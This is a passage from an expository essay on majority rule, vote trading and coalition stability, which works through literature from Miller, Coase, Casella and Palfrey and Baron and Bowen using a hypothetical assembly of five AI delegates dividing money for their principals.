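Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, objected that Miller "can't have it both ways". If cycles could lead to any outcome, small groups with extreme views would sometimes win against the wishes of most voters, and decisions would resemble a random draw. Mackie thinks this would endanger a democracy more than losers' hope of winning later would strengthen it. But Miller had also argued that outcomes stay near the centre when voters think ahead. In that case, the cycle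 runs only through similar, moderate options, and a minority far from the centre almost never wins.

Mackie also points out that a change of majority need not change the decision. Suppose five voters' favourite policies are arranged like the five dots on a die. The voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the other four, and all six of these possible coalitions would choose the middle policy. The voters at the corners would take turns in the majority without any change in policy.

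This is a good objection to Miller's account of ordinary politics, but it is much weaker when the assembly is dividing money. No moderate split of the 60 units beats every other split, and a principal whose delegate joins the majority is visibly better off. Mackie acknowledges that pure division problems are an exception, in which theory places almost no limit on where votes can end up. A random trio of winners would also not be disastrous here, because the principals would still receive all 60 units between them.

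### Why real assemblies seem stable

Legislatures do not constantly overturn their own decisions, even though cycles are easy to construct. Grofman and Uhlaner write that cyclical majorities are "almost never observed", and Feld and Grofman contrast their rarity in practice with theories that suggested they should be common. Tullock made this puzzle famous in *Why so much stability* (1981) and explained it by logrolling, in which members trade their votes on one measure for votes on another, so that most of them get something they want.

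Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, takes nearly the opposite view, that vote trading is one of the main sources of cycles. An example adapted from Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* shows how a trade can start one. Three voters are deciding on a park and a bridge. Ann wants both. Ben wants the park but cares more about stopping the bridge, while Cara wants the bridge but cares more about stopping the park. If they vote on each project separately, both pass by two votes to one. Ben and Cara would each rather have neither project than both, so they can agree to vote against both. But Ann can then offer Ben the park without the bridge, which is Ben's favourite outcome and better for Ann than nothing. Ann and Cara would then both like to add the bridge, which brings back the plan that Ben and Cara traded votes to defeat.

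So trading can undo a settlement as easily as it creates one. Tullock's explanation works only if members keep their bargains after someone offers them a better one. Legislators who expect to deal with each other for years often keep them.

Another explanation is that the rules of legislatures prevent most alternatives from coming to a vote. Shepsle and Weingast (2012) distinguish cycles in what voters prefer from cycles in how they vote. A majority might prefer some amendment to the bill that has just passed, but if a committee controls the agenda, or the order of votes leaves no place for the amendment, outsiders will not see the cycle. To find it, they would have to know how members would vote on every pair of options. The rarity of voting cycles is therefore only weak evidence that preferences do not cycle.

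Mackie doubts that the preferences are cyclical either. Early researchers estimated how often cycles occur by assuming that every possible ranking of the options was equally common among voters. That assumption makes cycles as likely as they can be, and it is unrealistic because people share many concerns. Mackie also cites a reanalysis of laboratory votes by William Bianco and colleagues, who used the "uncovered set" to predict the results. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats, and the uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. This set is usually small and central, and 93% of the outcomes fell within it.

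An assembly of AI delegates that divides money would lack several of these sources of stability. Dividing a fixed sum sets the principals' interests against one another. If any delegate may make a proposal, no committee can block a counteroffer. Delegates could also compare far more deals than legislators have time to consider. Mackie reports that some legislatures settle disputes that are only about who gets what by giving nearly everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness, and principals could instruct their delegates to divide the money this way. Otherwise, the stability of human legislatures is a poor reason to expect a majority of delegates to last.

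### The hope that cheap bargaining serves everyone

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost, they will find every deal that benefits all of them. A factory and its neighbour would agree on the amount of smoke that is best for them jointly, whether the law gives the factory a right to pollute or the neighbour a right to clean air. The law would affect only who pays whom. Krier expects AI agents to bring this ideal much closer. In one of Krier's examples, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find a price that every nearby homeowner would accept. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions.

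If the same held for votes, D and E would have less to fear. If a majority was about to do them serious harm, they would be willing to pay more to prevent it than the majority stood to gain. Parisi (2001), in *Political Coase Theorem*, worked out a version of this idea. If all voters can bargain over the majority's policy and enforce their deals, they arrive at a single stable policy. When the voters' preferences have a similar shape, this policy lies at the "center of mass" of their favourite policies, whichever coalition starts out in control.

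Suppose the five delegates are deciding how many evenings a month a town square may host concerts. The principals of A, B and C want none, D's wants 5 and E's wants 10. Each principal's loss, in units of money, is the square of the distance between the decision and that principal's favourite. Without bargaining, the majority allows no concerts, which costs D's principal 25 units and E's 100. The average of the five favourites is 3 evenings. Moving from none to 3 costs the principals of A, B and C 9 units each, or 27 in total, but saves D's principal 21 and E's 51. D and E can therefore compensate the other three in full and still leave their own principals 45 units better off in total.

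*Votes and Outcomes* makes a similar case for trading votes across issues. Politicians give up votes on matters they care little about in return for votes on matters they care about more. If the trades are costless and enforceable, the politicians' combined welfare rises.

Even the optimists admit that some obstacles to bargaining will remain. Parisi mentions that large groups are hard to organise and that representatives may serve themselves. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make deals cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. They leave the net effect on welfare open.

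Holcombe blames much of the unfairness in politics on unequal bargaining costs. People who can negotiate with one another easily make policy among themselves, while everyone else finds it too hard to join in. Giving every person an equally capable delegate would remove this barrier. It would not help D and E in the division of 60 units, because they can already talk to anyone they like but still need a third vote.

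### What efficiency leaves undecided

A deal is efficient if no other deal would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Every division that hands out all 60 units is efficient, including (12, 12, 12, 12, 12), (20, 20, 20, 0, 0) and (60, 0, 0, 0, 0). Coase's argument rules out wasting units but does not determine who should get them, which is the only thing the delegates disagree about.

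Free bargaining may also fail to settle on any deal, as Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981). In their example, smoke from two factories harms a laundry. All three firms together can earn $40,000 a day. If the factories have the right to pollute, they can earn $15,000 without the laundry, while the laundry can earn $31,000 with one factory or $36,000 with the other. To keep every pair from leaving, the three firms would have to give each pair at least what it could earn alone. Those amounts add up to $82,000, which counts each firm's share twice because each belongs to two pairs, so the three would need $41,000, or $1,000 more than they can earn together.

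If the factories must instead compensate the laundry for the smoke, they can earn nothing as a pair, and the three firms can find a stable division. So the starting rights can determine whether bargaining ends at all, as well as who pays whom. Majority rule puts the five delegates in a position like the polluting factories', because many groups can each do well without the rest.

### Paying a majority to stop

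Even when everyone agrees to stop a wasteful project, the people it would have hurt may not be much better off. Suppose the principals of A, B and C would gain 15 units each from a project, and those of D and E would lose 30 each. The gains total 45 and the losses 60, for a net loss of 15. If the delegates vote without bargaining, the project passes by three to two.

With free side payments, the project does not go ahead. If A, B and C bargain as a group, they will drop it for anything over 45 units. D and E will pay anything under 60 to stop it. Suppose the two sides settle on 48.

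| Outcome | A, B and C, each | D and E, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The project passes | +15 | −30 | −15 |
| D and E pay to stop it | +16 | −24 | 0 |

Bargaining has prevented the waste, but it has saved D and E only 6 of the 30 units that each stood to lose. Each is 24 units worse off than if nobody had thought of the project. At the next session A, B and C can propose another project, even one of little use to them. If it gave each of them a single unit and cost D and E 30 each, the threat would still be believable, because the majority would gain by carrying it out. D and E would again be willing to pay up to 60 units between them to stop it.

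The price of at least 45 depends on A, B and C sticking together. D and E need only one more vote to defeat the project, and C might sell its vote for 16. A and B would then each lose 15, so together they could offer C up to 30 to stay, bringing C's total from the project to 45. D and E could outbid them, but A might offer to vote against the project for less.

No set of payments would end this contest. D, E and C can defeat the project by themselves, so they will accept an arrangement only if C receives everything that D and E pay. Otherwise the three could keep the difference for themselves. The same is true of D and E with either A or B, but A, B and C cannot each receive the whole payment. If D and E pay nothing, A, B and C will pass the project. The core is therefore empty again, even though everyone can see that the project should not go ahead. D and E could end up paying 45 units or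 more if A, B and C act as a bloc, compared with 16 if the three sell their votes separately.

### Promises by those in power

D and E would pay once for a promise that the majority will never propose such a project again, but they may not be able to buy one. Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to use it later, because no court above them can enforce the promise. If D and E expect A, B and C to take the 48 units and then propose the same project again, they have no reason to pay. The project then goes ahead and destroys 15 units that a reliable promise would have saved.

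In *The Political Coase Theorem*, which shares its main title with Parisi's article, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas report a laboratory experiment that supports this reasoning. Groups reached better outcomes overall when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players could commit themselves more than others and when using those options required redistributing political power.

If AI delegates can make binding promises, D and E might be able to offer A, B and C concessions in return for a lasting promise not to exploit them. But the majority would know how much it could extract from D and E in every future session, and would demand concessions to match. A, B and C could also make binding promises to one another, which would keep their demands high.

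### Who starts with which rights

Krier does address the question of who can threaten whom. Bargaining needs a starting position, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and Krier calls the choice between them "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". A poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash, so the starting rights influence both who ends up rich and which deals people make. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. The state would still enforce rights and contracts.

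In the example of the harmful project, if the principals of D and E have a right not to suffer the harm, A, B and C must pay them at least 60 units for permission. The project is worth only 45 units to A, B and C, so they drop it, and D and E pay nothing. The outcome is as efficient as before, but D and E are each 24 units better off than when they had to buy off the majority.

Krier also worries about the opposite danger, in which a few people with a right to refuse demand excessive payment from everyone else. The proposed remedies include a fee on those who repeatedly name extravagant prices, and a rule that any coalition that vetoes a project must reimburse what others lose by the veto. Krier has in mind homeowners who block housing that many people need. Applied mechanically to the project above, however, the rule would legally require D and E to pay A, B and C the 45 units they had hoped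 to gain, which a majority could otherwise have extracted by threat. To avoid this, someone has to make another decision about rights, namely which disappointed hopes count as losses.

Krier distinguishes two ways for agents to settle disputes. In commercial matters, such as delivery routes, the outcome depends on what people are willing to pay. In matters of community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, each person has an equal vote. Equal votes protect the poor from the rich, but they do not protect D and E from A, B and C. When discussing what could go wrong with this kind of voting, Krier worries that minorities will use their improved coordination to hold majorities hostage, but does not mention that a majority could use it against a minority.

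Krier calls Acemoglu's problem tricky and suggests that open, recorded negotiations make it politically damaging to seize what belongs to others, and that automated audits can catch corruption. Those measures would help against officials who take secret bribes. But a bloc that takes 60 units by open and lawful votes has little to hide, and publicity will restrain it only if its own principals object or if some authority outside the assembly can step in. Rights are a stronger protection, provided that the same three votes cannot repeal them.

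Krier predicts that agents would stop renegotiating and settle into stable arrangements on most issues, because constant bargaining uses up computing power. That might well stop the cycle among the five delegates. A, B and C could then remain the majority just because they held a deal when the others decided that another round of offers was no longer worth the computing power.

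## When opinions alone create a permanent majority

A, B and C would need no deal if their principals agreed with one another. On matters of opinion, such as whether to close the main street to cars, three of the five principals could hold the same views every time.

Miller's 1992 paper describes which patterns of opinion keep the same voters winning and which give the others a chance.

### Permanent winners and permanent losers

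Miller defines winning by what voters prefer, so a voter can be classed as a winner or loser before anyone votes. Suppose an odd number of voters each rank the same options, with no ties. For every pair of options, a majority then prefers one to the other. A permanent winner is a voter who agrees with the majority about every pair, and a permanent loser disagrees with it about every pair.

If there is a permanent winner or a permanent loser, majority preference has no cycle. Suppose voter $i$ is a permanent winner. For any options $x$ and $y$, the majority prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $i$ does, so the majority's ranking is the same as $i$'s and, like any one person's ranking, has no cycle. If voter $j$ is a permanent loser, the majority's ranking is the reverse of $j$'s, and reversing a ranking cannot create a cycle.

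All permanent winners therefore rank the options identically. This kind of permanent majority requires more than half of the voters to rank every pair of options the same way, even two options that have no chance of passing.

The converse is false, because an assembly can be free of cycles and still have no permanent winner or loser. The table uses the rankings from Miller's counterexample for three voters choosing a site for a library.

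| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | East | South | Centre |
| 2 | Centre | Centre | Centre | East |
| 3 | East | North | East | North |
| 4 | South | South | North | South |

The centre beats every other site by two votes to one, and the majority's ranking of the other sites has no cycle. But each voter loses when the centre competes with that voter's favourite and wins when it competes with either of the other two sites. Stable decisions are therefore weak evidence that the same voters always win. With only three options, however, the absence of a cycle guarantees that at least one voter always wins. If one majority prefers $x$ to $y$ and another prefers $y$ to $z$, at least one voter belongs to both, and that voter must also share the majority's preference for $x$ over $z$.

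A single permanent winner may be harmless. Suppose the five delegates are choosing a speed limit of 20, 30 or 40. A's and B's principals want 20, C's principal wants 30, and D's and E's principals want 40. C is a permanent winner because C's principal is in the middle, but every other delegate wins some comparisons. If C's principal also wanted 20, A, B and C would be a permanent majority, and D and E would lose every comparison. Miller proves that when all the options lie on one scale and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite, permanent losers can exist only if the majority's favourite is at one end of the scale.

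### Coalitions of minorities

Most assemblies decide many separate issues. For this case Miller assumes that each issue has two possible answers, and that a voter's view on one issue does not depend on how the assembly decides the others. A voter who holds the majority view on every issue is a universal winner. Two universal winners may disagree about which issue matters more, so they are not always permanent winners in the stricter sense. But if the assembly votes on one issue at a time and everyone votes sincerely, universal winners win every vote.

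In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs described how voters who are each in the minority on some issue can join forces to defeat the majority. Suppose the five delegates are deciding whether to close the main street to cars and whether to let bars stay open late.

| Issue | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Late bars | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

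If everyone votes sincerely, both measures pass by three votes to two. But suppose C's principal cares more about stopping late bars than about closing the street, and D's cares more about keeping the street open than about late bars. C can agree to vote against closing the street in exchange for D's vote against late bars. E opposes both measures, so both now fail by three votes to two. C, D and E have formed a coalition of minorities that defeats A and B on both measures.

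Miller lists the conditions that make this possible. Stated for an assembly of any size, they are:

1. Each trader holds the majority view on one issue and the minority view on the other.
2. The traders are not all in the minority on the same issue.
3. Each cares more about the issue on which they are in the minority.
4. Together with those who hold the minority view on both issues, they are more than half of the voters.

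If instead A, B and C want both measures and D and E want neither, the trade is impossible. C already gets everything it wants, so it has no reason to trade votes with D or E.

### How much opinions have to overlap

In a large assembly, most patterns of opinion lie between these two cases. Suppose 60% of voters support each of two measures. If opinions on the two are unrelated, 36% of voters hold both majority views (0.6 × 0.6), 16% hold neither (0.4 × 0.4), and the remaining 48% hold one majority view and one minority view. The 16% would rather defeat both measures than pass both. To form a majority, they need slightly more than 34% of voters to join them, which is about 71% of those with mixed views.

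Opinions often go together, however. Let $r$ be the overlap, meaning the amount by which the group with both majority views exceeds the 36% expected when opinions are unrelated. The group with neither view grows by the same amount, and the mixed group shrinks by twice as much. If $F$ is the fraction of mixed voters who care more about the issue they are losing, a majority prefers defeating both measures when

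$$0.16 + r + F(0.48 - 2r) > 0.5.$$

| Overlap, in points | Both majority views | Neither | Mixed | Share of the mixed group needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 20% | 0% | 80% | over 62.5% |
| 0 | 36% | 16% | 48% | over 71% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% | 38% | over 76% |
| 10 | 46% | 26% | 28% | over 86% |
| 14 | 50% | 30% | 20% | impossible |
| 24 | 60% | 40% | 0% | impossible |

At an overlap of 14 points, the mixed group and the voters with neither majority view together make up exactly half of the assembly, one vote short of a majority. Above 14 points, the voters with both majority views are a majority by themselves. At 24 points nobody is mixed, and the same 60% win every vote.

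Well before 14 points, the coalition can win only if most mixed voters care more about the issue on which they are in the minority. If they were equally likely to care more about either issue, only 40% of the assembly would prefer to defeat both measures when opinions are unrelated. Coalitions of minorities are therefore most likely when the people on the losing side of an issue have the most at stake in it, as shopkeepers do when a town wants to close their street.

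Before any trading, the average voter gets their way on 60% of the issues at every level of overlap, but how evenly those wins are spread depends on the overlap. Miller measures this by the average distance between a voter's share of wins and the overall average. That distance is 29 percentage points when opinions are unrelated and 48 when they overlap completely.

Adding issues makes the difference much larger. Suppose there are five issues, each with a 60% majority. If opinions on them are unrelated, only about 8% of voters hold the majority view on all five, and about 1% hold it on none. If the same voters are in the majority every time, the figures are still 60% and 40%. So a permanent majority based on opinion alone becomes very unlikely as the number of issues grows, unless one division, such as religion or region, decides people's views on nearly all of them.

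### What skilled vote traders would change

Delegates that trade votes well would find more coalitions of minorities than people do. To do this, they would need to know how much each issue matters to their principals, as well as which side their principals favor. If C's delegate didn't know that C cares more about late bars than about the street, it might trade away the more important vote.

Skilled delegates could also overturn decisions with fewer traders than the table suggests. In an assembly of 100 where opinions on two measures are unrelated, each measure passes by 60 votes to 40. Of the 48 mixed voters, 24 support only the first measure and 24 support only the second. If 11 from each group trade votes, both measures fail by 51 votes to 49. This takes 22 mixed voters, or about 46% of them, rather than 71%.

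But mixed voters with the opposite priorities can trade votes to restore the measures. Casella and Palfrey (2018) prove in *Trading Votes for Votes* that, with two issues and any group free to trade, trading ends at whichever result a majority prefers, passing both measures or defeating both. A few quick traders can win for a while, but scattered minorities need the full 71% for the result to last. Faster trading would help them only where enough voters already have the right priorities.

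Trading votes for votes cannot help a minority whose opponents agree on everything. In Casella and Palfrey's model, voters trade only if all of them gain, and a voter who is already winning on every issue has nothing to gain. If A, B and C all want both measures, only D and E could trade, and however they exchange their votes, they have two out of five on each issue. Miller saw hope for losers in the prospect that a later majority will include them, but that depends on members of the current majority disagreeing about something.

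D and E could still offer C money. If they care much more about the street than C does, C may sell its vote for less than the street is worth to them. *Vote Trading with and without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) models two groups that disagree over one decision and can buy and sell votes. The minority wins less often than would be best for everyone together when the group leaders arrange the trades, and too often when individuals trade in an anonymous market. A majority that sells as a group is therefore harder to buy off, as in the example of the harmful project.

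A market for votes can also let one voter decide the outcome. In the equilibrium that Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) construct in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, this happens whenever voters trade any votes.

Opponents can also divide a majority by raising a new question. Levmore (2005), in *Public Choice Defended*, thinks they can eventually split almost any winning coalition "unless voters are inhumanly homogeneous". In one example, a majority wants to give foreign aid to Egypt, and an opponent tries to split that majority by proposing that Egypt must spend the money in the United States.

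Suppose C's principal wants a public swimming pool more than the closed street, but the other four oppose the pool. D and E can offer to vote for the pool if C votes against closing the street. C, D and E then have three votes on both questions. Skilled delegates could quickly search for questions that allow such trades, but A and B can respond by supporting the pool themselves. C would then get both the pool and the closed street, while D and E would still be outvoted on the street and would also have a pool they opposed.

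Many American state legislatures also limit this tactic by requiring each bill to deal with a single subject, which makes it harder to attach a divisive addition. Levmore notes that voting on one matter at a time may help poorly organised majorities to prevail. Delegates can still trade a vote on one bill for a vote on another.

### Where the trading stops

Casella and Palfrey prove that vote trading can always reach a point where no group has a trade that benefits all its members, however many voters and issues there are. This holds even though one trade can create opportunities for another. If every available trade has some chance of happening, trading will eventually reach that point.

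Casella and Palfrey's reasoning is easiest to follow when two voters swap single votes that decide close issues. Each voter's score is the number of votes they hold on each issue multiplied by how much they care about it, added up over all issues. In a profitable swap, each voter gives up a vote on an issue they care about less for one on an issue they care about more, so both scores rise. The scores cannot rise forever because the number of votes is limited. Larger trades can lower a score, but Casella and Palfrey show that there is always a sequence of trades in which this happens only a limited number of times.

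This is consistent with the cycle over the park and the bridge because traders in Casella and Palfrey's model hand over their actual ballots. In the cycle, Ben and Cara agreed to vote against both projects, but Ben had only promised his vote, so Ann could lure him away by offering the park alone. Had they exchanged ballots, Ben would have given Cara his vote on the park in return for hers on the bridge. Cara would then hold two of the three votes on the park, and Ben two of the three on the bridge. The cycle would end because neither could back out alone, and Ann could pass a project only by persuading one of them to give up the vote they had traded for.

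Vote trading may end in a poor outcome. Suppose one combination of decisions would beat every other in a majority vote. It must include the majority position on every issue, since changing any minority position to the majority one would please more voters than it displeased. The assembly would therefore have chosen this combination without trading, so trading can only preserve it or lose it.

When five voters trade votes on three issues, a majority can lose its preferred outcome. In an example by Casella and Palfrey, a majority prefers passing all three proposals to any other result, and all three would pass if everyone voted sincerely. After three trades, each of which benefits both partners, only one proposal passes. By then one voter holds three of the five votes on another proposal and will not trade them away, and no remaining trade can restore the majority's preferred outcome.

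In a laboratory study with the same main title, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested how people trade votes. University students formed committees of five that decided on two or three issues. The experimenters told everyone how much each member would earn from winning each issue, and any two members could swap a vote on one issue for a vote on another. Trading stayed open for two or three minutes, and each trade added ten seconds.

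In 76% of rounds with two issues and 64% of rounds with three, the students reached a point where no pair could gain from another trade. More than 80% of rounds ended at most one trade away from such a point. On average, the students ended up with extra votes wherever the theory predicted a net purchase and fewer wherever it predicted a net sale.

But they took different steps from those in the theory. Many of their trades changed no decision and only gave them more votes on issues they cared about, perhaps as protection against later trades by others. The data also clearly ruled out that they foresaw the full consequences of their trades. In the published version, Casella and Palfrey (2021) also find more support for the predicted end points than for the predicted steps.

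AI delegates would probably miss fewer profitable trades than students who had three minutes and an unfamiliar screen. But the students came close to the predicted end points, which are not always good for the voters. Casella and Macé (2020) review theory and experiments in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient because each trade also affects people who took no part in it.

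### Trades that leave everyone worse off

William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 how bad these side effects can be. In their example, as Casella and Macé retell it, three voters (here called P, Q and R) decide on six proposals. The table shows how much each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes. A proposal that fails is worth zero to everyone.

| Proposal | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
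| 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter gains 2 in total. But Q and R can do better by voting together to defeat proposals 1 and 2. Each gives up a gain of 2 and avoids a loss of 4. P and Q can then do the same with proposals 3 and 4, and P and R with proposals 5 and 6.

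| After | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q and R trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| P and R trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves both partners 2 better off and the third voter 6 worse off. Each voter takes part in two trades and is left out of one, so each ends up 2 worse off. Uslaner and Davis (1975), whose article is also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the same thing can happen when proposals need unanimous support.

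Refusing to trade does not protect a voter. If P had stayed out, Q and R would still have made the first trade and left P with −4. All three could agree to reverse the trades. Casella and Palfrey prove that if the whole assembly can trade as one group, trading never stops at a result when some alternative is better for everyone. Delegates that bargain with little effort could organise such a deal more easily than people can.

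Q and R can do better by trading only with each other. After defeating proposals 1 and 2, they can also defeat 3 and 6, which gains each of them another 1. Only proposals 4 and 5 then pass. Q and R get 5 each, while P gets −8 and loses on all six proposals.

If Q and R have only promised to vote together, P can break them up by offering Q a deal to pass proposals 1, 5 and 6 and defeat the rest, which would give Q 8 and P 1. But if Q and R have exchanged ballots, Q cannot accept, because R already holds two of the three votes on proposals 1 and 6.

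## How commitments turn a passing majority into a lasting one

Q and R can exchange ballots only for proposals already before the assembly, but A, B and C want to control how 60 units are divided in proposals that nobody has made yet. Unless they can bind their future votes, their bloc depends on promises. D and E will try to break it by offering C more than the 20 units it gets from A and B.

### What C gives up by taking a bribe

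Suppose that if C changes sides once, A and B will never include it again and will always find another partner. C would then be exchanging 20 units at every later session for a single payment. Let $\delta$ now stand for the value of a unit at the next session relative to a unit today. It is below 1 if the principal would rather have units sooner, or if the assembly might stop meeting. C's place in the bloc is worth

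$$20 + 20\delta + 20\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{20}{1-\delta}.$$

With C's vote, D and E can control all 60 units at one session, so they can offer C at most 60 from that session. C has no reason to accept even 60 if $20/(1-\delta)$ is at least 60, which requires the next session to count at least two thirds as much as the present one. A bribe of 25 fails even if $\delta$ is as low as 0.2.

AI delegates could meet far more often than human legislators, which would raise $\delta$ by shortening the wait between sessions. If they meet weekly and a unit is worth 5% less when it arrives a year later, C's place is worth about 20,000 units, more than 300 times the largest bribe. C's place would be worth less if the assembly might close or C's principal might leave.

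### When exclusion is a credible threat

A threat works only if the target believes the others would carry it out. A and B lose nothing by dropping C, because D has been getting zero and will supply the third vote for 20 units or less. Punishing a partner usually means losing their help, but in a bare majority any outsider can replace it.

C might hope that D and E would let it keep its place in a new majority. Suppose they promise C 25 units at every session, and $\delta$ is 0.9. C's present place is worth 200 units if it is secure. A place in the new majority would be worth 250 if that majority lasted. But A and B would immediately try to win D back, and if they succeeded after one session, C would end up with a total of 25 units. C should move only if it thinks the new majority has at least a 78% chance of lasting. So D and E have to persuade C that they are reliable, which is much harder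 than outbidding A and B.

The threat to exclude C is weaker if C expects to be forgiven. Once it is excluded and receives nothing, C can offer to come back for 10 units, and A and B would save money by accepting. If C expects them to take it back at 20 units after it misses one session, betrayal costs it only 18 units in later income, so any bribe above 38 is worth taking. Missing three sessions would cost it about 49 units, enough to make it refuse even a bribe of 60. So A and B can deter C without excluding it forever, as long as they turn down its cheap offers for a while.

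The threat fails altogether at a session that everyone knows is the last. It is also weaker if ballots are secret, because A cannot tell whether B or C has changed sides.

### Political parties as standing coalitions

Legislators face the same temptation, and political parties are one answer to it. Thomas Schwartz explained parties this way in an unpublished 1989 paper, "Why Parties?", and John Aldrich developed the idea in a 1995 book with the same main title. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) uses Aldrich's numbers to retell the example of three legislators who each have a bill that benefits its sponsor and harms the other two.

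| Bill | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 3 |

If each legislator judges every bill separately, all three bills fail and everyone gets zero. If all three pass, everyone gets 1. But legislators 1 and 2 can do better by passing X and Y and rejecting Z. They then get 2 each, and legislator 3 loses 2. Schwartz called a group that stays together across many votes a long coalition.

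Legislator 3 can respond by proposing to legislator 1 that they pass X and reject Y. Legislator 1 would then get 3 instead of 2, and legislator 3 would lose 1 instead of 2. Legislators 2 and 3 would next prefer to reject X as well, and legislators 1 and 2 would then prefer to pass both X and Y again. This is a majority cycle. Schwartz (2021) proves in *Parties* that legislators have an effective incentive to form a long coalition if and only if the possible outcomes form a cycle. So wherever a majority can gain by sticking together, outsiders can also tempt one of its members to leave.

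Parties hold on to members partly by making membership valuable in ways that a rival cannot match. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, compare membership of the majority party in the US House of Representatives to a bond, meaning property that a member forfeits by breaking an agreement. The House Democrats' rules required members to vote with most of their party on the choice of Speaker, committee chairs and committee members. An expelled member lost committee seats, the seniority that went with them, any favours that colleagues still owed, and perhaps the party's nomination at the next election.

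The other party could restore some of the seniority as a "signing bonus". But if it was still in the minority, it could not offer the majority's larger staff, which on most committees was at least twice the size of its own. Even a new majority could not pass a law to make voters comfortable with a candidate's new party label. The evidence for this account comes from the party's rules, but Cox and McCubbins have to infer some of the obligations. For example, no rule explicitly required members to support the party's version of the House's procedures.

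A leader can also tie one vote to everything else that members want. In July 1993, some members of British prime minister John Major's own party helped defeat him over the Maastricht Treaty on European union. Cox and McCubbins recount that Major then made the treaty a matter of confidence, so another defeat would have brought down the government. The rebels then supported him.

Lasting coalitions do not need every member's vote every time. Schwartz cites research finding that members of the majority party in the US Congress often sided with their constituents against the party, but almost never when the party needed their votes. An observer who counted disagreements could therefore underestimate how firmly such a bloc holds together.

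### Fear of exclusion

A majority may last even if nobody plans to punish defectors. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, study an assembly that divides benefits among its members. At every session, a randomly chosen member proposes a new division. If a majority doesn't approve it, the division that the last majority chose stays in force.

Suppose three members are dividing 60 units, and two of them have agreed to take 30 each. If one of the two helps to overturn this division, the search for partners starts again and everyone has an equal chance of being left out, so each member's future share averages 20. With $\delta$ at 0.8, a defector who took all 60 units now and averaged 20 afterwards would have 140 in total. Keeping 30 at every session is worth 150, keeping 28 is worth exactly 140, and keeping 27 is worth less. The agreement can therefore last if each partner keeps at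 least 28, as in (30, 30, 0), (29, 29, 2) and (28, 28, 4). Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2016) predicted these lasting divisions in *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, for an experiment with the same numbers.

Daniel Diermeier and colleagues called this motive the "fear of exclusion". Applying it to the five delegates gives C an average of 12 units per session after a breakup. That is better than permanent exclusion, so C has to care more about the future to refuse the same bribe.

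| Single payment offered to C | $\delta$ needed if A and B exclude C for good | $\delta$ needed if all five have equal chances afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

These calculations show how a majority could last, but not that it will, because a game of this kind can have many equilibria, which are sets of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own. As Baron and colleagues report, Tasos Kalandrakis found an equilibrium of the same game in which whoever makes the proposal takes all the money, so the winner changes at random. Much depends on how members vote when the old and new divisions are equally good for them. Majorities can last if members keep the old one, but Kalandrakis assumed that they accept the new one.

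Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2015) showed that almost any division can last if members are patient enough, some members can have better prospects than others, and the assembly is allowed to leave some units unspent. Ken Binmore and Jon Eguia said that this result "leaves us with shattered predictive power".

The same problem arises if each session starts afresh, as it does for A to E. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman prove in *Persistence of power* (2020) that members need to remember only who last departed from the expected behaviour, and to exclude that person. In an assembly of five, this can sustain any division of the money, however little members care about the future. If A, B, D and E all vote against a surprise proposal, C's vote cannot save it, and supporting it only gets C excluded.

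The proof covers only one member changing course at a time, which is a serious limitation. C, D and E can outvote A and B if they change course together. Some trio could always gain from this, because the core is empty. Exclusion therefore protects a majority only while its opponents cannot form a rival majority whose members trust one another.

### An experiment with leaders who could stay in power

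Since theory allows so many outcomes, Agranov and colleagues tested what people would do. They had 105 New York University students repeatedly divide 200 tokens in groups of three. After each division there was a 70% chance of another. A proposal needed two votes to pass. If it failed, the number of tokens fell by a fifth and a new agenda setter was chosen at random. Each student played eight such games, with a new group each time.

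In one version, a random draw chose the setter for every new division. In the other, the group voted after each successful proposal on whether to keep the setter. If members ignored the past, both versions would produce the same result. The setter would keep 147 tokens and give 53 to one partner, and in the second version the other two members would then vote the setter out, hoping to get the job.

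The students behaved very differently. By the second half of the session, 92% of the groups that could keep their setter had the same one for all of the first four divisions, compared with 9% of groups with randomly chosen setters. A setter who stayed on and shared with only one partner chose the same partner as before about 90% of the time.

| Division when the group could keep its setter | Share of outcomes |
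|---|---|
| Two members share equally | 31% |
| All three share equally | 27% |
| Two members share unequally | 26% |
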